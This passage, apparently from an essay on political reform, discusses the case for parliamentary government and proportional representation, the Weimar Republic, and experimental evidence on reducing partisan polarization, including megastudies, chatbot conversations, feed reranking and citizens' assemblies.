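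Santos also estimates the value of promoting parliamentary government. Santos assumes that an average country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting it in a given year, and that $1 million of advocacy would raise that chance by 6.5 percent, or 0.000065 in absolute terms. If the change raised the output of a $400 billion economy by 20 percent, or $80 billion, the expected benefit would be about $5.2 million. This result depends heavily on the assumed 1 in 1,000 chance. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit would be $520,000, less than the $1 million cost. The estimate covers only economic gains, not reductions in s-risks.

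The evidence on liberty has a similar problem. Vinding notes that the 21 countries with the best civil liberties scores in one index all scored above 9 out of 10 for their elections. When Vinding made a similar point about press freedom in the interview with Clearer Thinking, Greenberg asked which way the causation runs. Elections and liberties probably support each other, since an election means little if the government can jail its critics. We therefore can't infer from the correlation what would happen if a country changed only one of them.

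In its *Medium Investigation*, Founders Pledge, an organization that advises donors, is about 60 percent confident that institutional structure is a major reason why some governments' policies work out better than others'. That level of confidence seems about right for the claims about parliamentary government and proportional representation. The claim that democracies rarely fight each other deserves much more confidence.

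### The Weimar Republic

Vinding suggests, following Santos, that Germany's partly presidential constitution may have helped Hitler take power, and the history largely supports this. The Weimar Republic had a directly elected president who could appoint the chancellor and issue emergency decrees. From 1930, governments without a parliamentary majority relied on those decrees. President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933, and a month later an emergency decree suspended basic civil liberties.

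But Weimar also had proportional representation, which Vinding recommends. The Nazis won 12 seats in 1928 with under 3 percent of the vote. Under plurality voting they would probably have won few or none, and might have remained obscure. In July 1932, however, they won 37 percent of the vote, by far the largest share, and plurality voting might have given them a majority of seats. Proportional representation gave them 230 of 608.

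In Weimar Germany, parliament's power to dismiss governments didn't save the republic. In July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together won more than half the seats, so they could bring down any government, but they would never have agreed on a replacement. In March 1933, parliament voted to let Hitler make laws without it, after the government had arrested or driven out the Communist members and stormtroopers had surrounded the building where the vote was held.

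West Germany's constitution dealt with several of these weaknesses while keeping proportional representation. Parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, and the president has little power. Election law also keeps most parties with less than 5 percent of the vote out of parliament. Weimar is therefore good evidence against giving a president broad emergency powers, but it doesn't show that a proportional parliamentary system is safe regardless of its other rules.

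### Is political reform worth the effort?

Baumann's 2020 overview is more cautious than Vinding's book. It considers three possible problems with politics: excessive polarization, poor government decisions, and neglect of future generations. But Baumann also thinks existing democracies may be quite good by historical standards. In that case, the main danger is that they get much worse, perhaps ending in a permanent dictatorship. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator, as under feudalism, when the basic power structure lasted for centuries while individual kings came and went.

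Baumann has several doubts about reform. Political dysfunction is a well-known problem, so people would probably have found any easy solutions already. Those in power often benefit from the current rules, and Britain still uses plurality voting after centuries of debate. Founders Pledge adds that voting reforms usually need a referendum or ballot initiative, and that most of these fail. Reforms may also backfire, because nobody can foresee all the effects of changing such a complex system.

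*The most neglected intervention in effective altruism* disagrees that the field is crowded, at least within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. It argues that the movement's other causes all depend on a political system that a hostile minority could capture. Both views may be correct, since many people work on electoral reform but few are effective altruists. Baumann allows for this, and suggests that newcomers could still be useful if existing reformers have poor incentives or are too attached to their favourite proposals.

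Baumann also warns against preferring reforms like new voting systems just because they are concrete. Norms may be equally important. Most people in democracies now consider it unacceptable to physically attack political opponents, but there is no comparable norm of describing opponents' views fairly. Such a norm might reduce conflict as much as a new voting system would, though it is harder to campaign for and measure.

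In *Thoughts on electoral reform*, also from 2020, Baumann favours proportional representation for parliaments but says that electoral reform is "probably not a 'top tier' intervention". Vinding is more enthusiastic, with a score of 6. Baumann spends much of the essay criticizing approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. One problem is that voting for your second choice can make your favourite lose.

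Pablo Stafforini replied in the comments that every voting system has some flaw of this kind, so finding one doesn't show that another system is better. He prefers to compare how well systems satisfy voters in simulated elections, and to support whichever alternative to plurality voting has the best chance of being adopted locally. This is sensible, but another commenter pointed out that countries rarely change their voting systems, so a mediocre reform could block a better one for a century.

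Baumann concludes that political reform is a top priority only if someone can find achievable and reliably beneficial proposals. Vinding sets a lower standard, arguing in a post about the book that we don't need to know the best policy to do much better than we do now, and that long-term projects are attractive because fewer people compete to work on them.

Political reform is a long-term project, however, and Baumann acknowledges in a footnote that transformative AI might arrive soon, in which case it may be better to focus on AI. New Zealand held its first election under proportional representation in 1996, ten years after an official recommendation to adopt it. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, a similar campaign starting today would probably finish too late to affect who is in power when it arrives.

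*In a time of rapid change we should re-examine system level* compares discussions of this kind to choosing a colour for the kitchen walls while the living room is on fire. That comparison is too harsh if the effects of AI take decades to unfold, because better institutions could still help to manage them. But if time is short, defending existing courts, elections and legislative checks makes more sense than campaigning for a new constitution.

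## What has been found to reduce polarization

CRS is looking for reliable, lasting ways to reduce polarization that don't backfire. Many short treatments make people feel warmer toward the other party for a while, but few have a measurable effect a month later. Some have made people more willing to accept undemocratic behaviour.

### A comparison of 25 treatments

In a megastudy, researchers test many treatments at once on similar groups of people, using the same questions. For *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) received 252 proposals from academics and practitioners through an open call and chose 25 with the help of an expert panel. They then randomly assigned 32,059 Democrats and Republicans from opt-in survey panels to one of these short online treatments or to a control condition.

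The researchers measured partisan animosity with a feeling thermometer and by giving each participant 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. People in the control group gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by an average of 2.2 cents. The treatments that improved feelings most also tended to raise the gifts most, which suggests that participants weren't just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

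Of the 25 treatments, 23 significantly reduced animosity. The average reduction was 5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as American animosity had grown in eight years. The most effective treatment, with a reduction of 10.5 points, was a video in which six British people separately state their opinions on issues like feminism and climate change. Each then builds a bar with a partner who strongly disagrees on one of those issues, though neither knows this yet. The partners watch recordings of each other's opinions and can then leave or discuss them over a beer, and all three pairs stay. According to *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, a brewery made the video as an advertisement, so it had a reason to show the pairs getting along.

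Another treatment corrected participants' false beliefs about the other party. They guessed how many of its supporters would back undemocratic actions, then saw survey results showing that few would. This reduced support for undemocratic practices by 5.8 points, more than any other treatment. Perhaps people tolerate rule-breaking by their own side partly because they expect the other side to break the rules anyway.

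Only six treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, and only five reduced support for partisan violence, by at most 2.8 points. Support for violence started at about 11 points out of 100, so it had less room to fall. This is only part of the explanation, because different treatments worked on different outcomes. Academics in the field had predicted a correlation of 0.46 between a treatment's effect on animosity and its effect on support for undemocratic practices, but the actual correlation was 0.25. The correlation between effects on animosity and effects on support for partisan violence was about zero.

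This makes sense if each attitude rests on different beliefs. A Farmers' voter in our invented country could come to like Harbour voters and still think a Farmers' government should ignore a court ruling, because their opinion of the court hasn't changed. Animosity was more closely linked to willingness to vote for an undemocratic candidate (0.56). Voelkel and colleagues suggest that this is because deserting such a candidate helps the other party, which is harder to do if you hate it. Animosity had a similar link to opposition to cooperation between the parties (0.60), which is encouraging for anyone who, like Baumann, worries about missed compromises.

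Some treatments backfired. One told participants that the news media stir up division to attract an audience, and that most Americans in both parties are tired of it. This reduced animosity by 10.2 points but increased support for undemocratic practices, as did three other treatments. A campaign that measured only animosity would have picked this message as one of the best. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. The video included scenes from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which some of them may have seen as a legitimate protest.

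About two weeks later, the researchers tested 10 of the treatments that had reduced animosity, including the seven strongest. Six still had a significant effect. On average, 32 percent of the original effect on animosity remained, but only 7 percent of the effect on support for undemocratic practices did.

### Why repetition may not help

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined 25 earlier studies of 77 treatments. The average treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, close to the megastudy's figure. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three-quarters of the effect was gone after a week and almost all of it after two. Slightly less of the effect lasted than in the megastudy, perhaps because Voelkel and colleagues followed up mostly their strongest treatments.

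Holliday and colleagues found in two experiments that giving people more treatment did not make the effects substantially larger or longer-lasting. In one, with 3,500 respondents, some people received several treatments in one sitting. In the other, with more than 5,000, some received a repeat treatment later.

Westwood argues that the effects fade because politicians and media companies gain votes and viewers from outrage, so individual treatments are "up against a powerful, unending tide". The experiments don't test this directly, and people might also return to their old feelings because they forget the treatment. Both explanations imply that a single video can't do much. If Westwood is right, even a long series will fail unless the incentives change.

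### Conversations with people

Holliday and colleagues still consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool, though it is hard to provide at scale. In Santoro and Broockman's *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Democrats and Republicans talked to each other about their idea of a perfect day. Affective polarization immediately fell by about as much as it had risen in two decades. The effect disappeared within three months, and even at the start it didn't extend to a broad range of attitudes about democratic accountability. Conversations about the parties' disagreements didn't reliably help.

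British evidence shows a similar short-run effect. In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, people who had talked with a supporter of another party rated such supporters 1.2 points higher on an 11-point sympathy scale than people still waiting to take part did. They were also more willing to talk politics with them again. The benefit was smaller when the partners disagreed.

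One problem with conversations across party lines is that people avoid them. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked American partisans to choose between discussing immigration with someone from the other party for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a length of time that the researchers varied. People had no preference when the time spent thinking about death was 9.65 minutes if the conversation partner was a person, but only 5.06 minutes if it was a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party.

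### Conversations with chatbots

Lira Luttges and colleagues then tested whether talking to such a chatbot helps. After a ten-minute conversation with it about environmental policy, Democrats rated Republicans at 29 degrees on the thermometer. Democrats who had instead debated with a chatbot about cats and dogs, or played Space Invaders, rated them at 17. In another experiment, 67 percent of people who had talked to a chatbot from the other side chose to talk to a real opponent rather than think about death, compared with 61 percent of those who had debated about cats and dogs.

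The chatbots exaggerated. The one playing a Republican was less concerned about the environment than real Republicans are. But Democrats had an even more distorted view of Republicans, so the conversation still made their beliefs more accurate. The benefit therefore depends on how wrong people are at the start, and the same chatbot could mislead someone whose beliefs were already accurate.

The effect also faded. In a further experiment with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised warmth by almost 10 points, but a week later the difference was about 1 point and no longer statistically significant. A different analysis found a small lasting effect. Lira Luttges and colleagues hope that repeated conversations could build lasting warmth, since a chatbot is always available. Boosters failed in Holliday and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason to doubt this, although they may all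 have been less engaging than a conversation.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested what makes such a conversation effective. They had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue with a chatbot that claimed to belong to either party and either agreed or disagreed with them. They compared each combination with the most predictable friendly one, an ally who agreed. Talking with an opponent who agreed reduced affective polarization by 5.3 points, mainly because people felt warmer toward the other party. Talking with an ally who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, but mainly because people felt cooler toward their own party.

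The second result is hardly an improvement, since people who cool toward their own party may dislike the other one as much as ever. When Kim and colleagues surveyed participants again at least four weeks later, the only remaining difference they found was that people who had talked with a disagreeing ally saw their party as further from their own views.

Other trials suggest that a chatbot's effect depends on its manner and the task. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had chatbots challenge 1,035 people's strongest political positions in different styles. *Designed to Agree* reports that people became less extreme and felt better about those who disagreed with them after talking with a chatbot that paraphrased their views and asked questions. In *Beyond argumentation*, a chatbot asked people to explain the arguments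 for their position. Participants with extreme views became more moderate and gave more money across party lines. But in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), affective polarization fell no more overall among people who wrote political arguments with an AI partner than among people who did a similar task without one.

Changes in opinion may last longer than changes in feeling. In an experiment in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), a chatbot reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effect persisted for a month. This was polarization over policy, so the result is little evidence of whether participants liked each other more. Chatbots could presumably also be used to increase polarization.

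### Changing what people see on social media

A change to a social media feed can affect users each time they see the feed, rather than through a single memorable experience. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds without X's help.

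An AI model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It classed posts with at least four of these features as harmful. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds for a week, which cut those participants' exposure to them by 91 percent. In a separate experiment, the extension added about 11 such posts a day to participants' feeds.

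People shown fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group did, while those shown more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of growth in partisan animosity in the United States. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also found no significant change in how much people used the site or shared posts.

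These effects are smaller than those of the best conversations, but people experienced them in ordinary life, and a platform could make the change permanent. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the experiment didn't measure whether the benefit would grow, stay the same or disappear over a year. Earlier feed experiments are less encouraging. During the 2020 election, researchers found no effect on polarization when Facebook and Instagram showed posts in chronological order. Some attempts to show people more content from the other party have reduced polarization, while others have increased it. The content of the posts may therefore matter more than which party they come from.

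It also matters who decides which posts to bury. A citizen who angrily warns that the other party plans to steal an election might be spreading hatred or telling the truth, and a classifier based on wording can't always distinguish the two.

### Four institutional proposals

If politicians and media companies profit from hostility, changing their incentives might have more lasting effects than trying to change how voters feel. *Changing discourse* (van der Veen, 2020) compared institutional remedies for polarization, including the four that CRS names. The thesis concluded that the best choice depends on the country, but that citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected citizens study an issue and make recommendations, looked the most promising in general. A later thesis by van der Veen (2021) found that polarization had risen among political elites but had fluctuated or declined among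 the public. That finding favours remedies that affect politicians directly, such as electoral reform, over citizens' assemblies.

**Proportional representation.** Ogren (2022), in *Voting Methods*, blames plurality voting for much of America's excessive polarization. With only two serious parties, each can win by making voters fear the other. Having several parties creates the incentive to cooperate that Vinding describes, and voters may come to like a party that governs with their own.

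Lee Drutman, an American political scientist who favours proportional representation, cites Gidron, Adams and Horne (2020), who compared the United States with 19 other Western democracies. They found stronger dislike between parties in countries with majoritarian elections, but also in countries with high unemployment and inequality. The same researchers later found that supporters of parties that had governed together felt warmer toward each other than their agreement on policy would predict. This warmth lasted long after the coalition had ended, longer than the effects of any of the short treatments.

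The main weakness of this evidence is that these countries didn't get their voting systems at random, and parties already on good terms are more likely to form coalitions. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro studied 12 rich countries over about four decades and found that affective polarization rose in half and fell in half, with the fastest rise in the United States. It fell in Britain, which uses plurality voting, and rose in Switzerland, which has used proportional representation for a century. Proportional representation probably helps when it forces rivals to share power, but it doesn't always do so.

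**Compulsory voting.** When voting is optional, a party may gain more by enraging its loyal supporters than by persuading anyone else. If everyone has to vote, those supporters turn out anyway, so the party has more reason to appeal to people in the middle.

Austria's states introduced and abolished compulsory voting at different times, which created a natural experiment. Hoffman, León and Lombardi (2017) found that compulsory voting raised turnout by about 10 percentage points. The extra voters tended to be non-partisan and uninterested in politics, as the theory requires. But the researchers found no evidence that election results or government spending changed. They didn't measure how voters felt about each other, so the evidence is indirect, but it gives little reason to expect a large effect on polarization.

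**Public service broadcasting.** A publicly funded broadcaster has less need to attract viewers with outrage, and it can give supporters of different parties the same basic facts. Boxell and colleagues found falling polarization in several countries, including Germany, Norway and Sweden, that spend much more per person on public broadcasting than the United States does. But Switzerland also spends much more, and polarization rose there. These countries also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of broadcasting.

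Evidence about individual news consumption suggests that public broadcasting may reduce polarization only modestly. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, people who saw extreme news sites from the opposing side became neither more hostile to that side's supporters nor more supportive of compromise. Governments can also turn public broadcasters into mouthpieces, as happened in Hungary, and private competitors are less vulnerable to this. Funding a public broadcaster therefore helps only if it stays independent when the government changes.

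**Citizens' assemblies.** The best evidence comes from deliberative polls, which resemble citizens' assemblies but usually end with a survey instead of a joint recommendation. In 2019, the organizers of America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend. Participants read balanced briefing material, discussed immigration, health care and other issues in small moderated groups, and questioned experts. Fishkin and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most, and felt roughly 13 points warmer toward each other. About a year later, participants still differed from a control group in their voting and political engagement. Most treatments have weaker evidence of a lasting effect, though greater engagement doesn't necessarily mean less hostility.

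*DeliberationBench* (2026) compared deliberative polls with conversations between individuals and AI models on the same questions. The average gap between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't shrink after the AI conversations, even though 44 percent of users said the conversation had changed their views. People can change their minds without narrowing the gap if some move toward the other party's views and others move away from them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the AI conversations lasted only about ten minutes.

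Discussion can also increase polarization. In 2005, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie gathered small groups of liberals in Boulder, Colorado, and of conservatives in Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal, the conservatives became more conservative, and disagreement within the groups shrank. People heard mostly arguments for what they already believed, with nobody from the other side there to answer them. An assembly therefore needs a mixed membership, and good moderators and balanced information probably help too.

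Even a well-run assembly of five hundred people directly affects only a tiny fraction of the American electorate. Everyone else hears about it, if at all, through the same politicians and media as before. Assemblies could have a wider effect if governments regularly acted on their recommendations, so that parties no longer had to fight over the most divisive issues. But the polls in Dallas measured only how deliberation affected participants, so they did not test its effect on the country as a whole.
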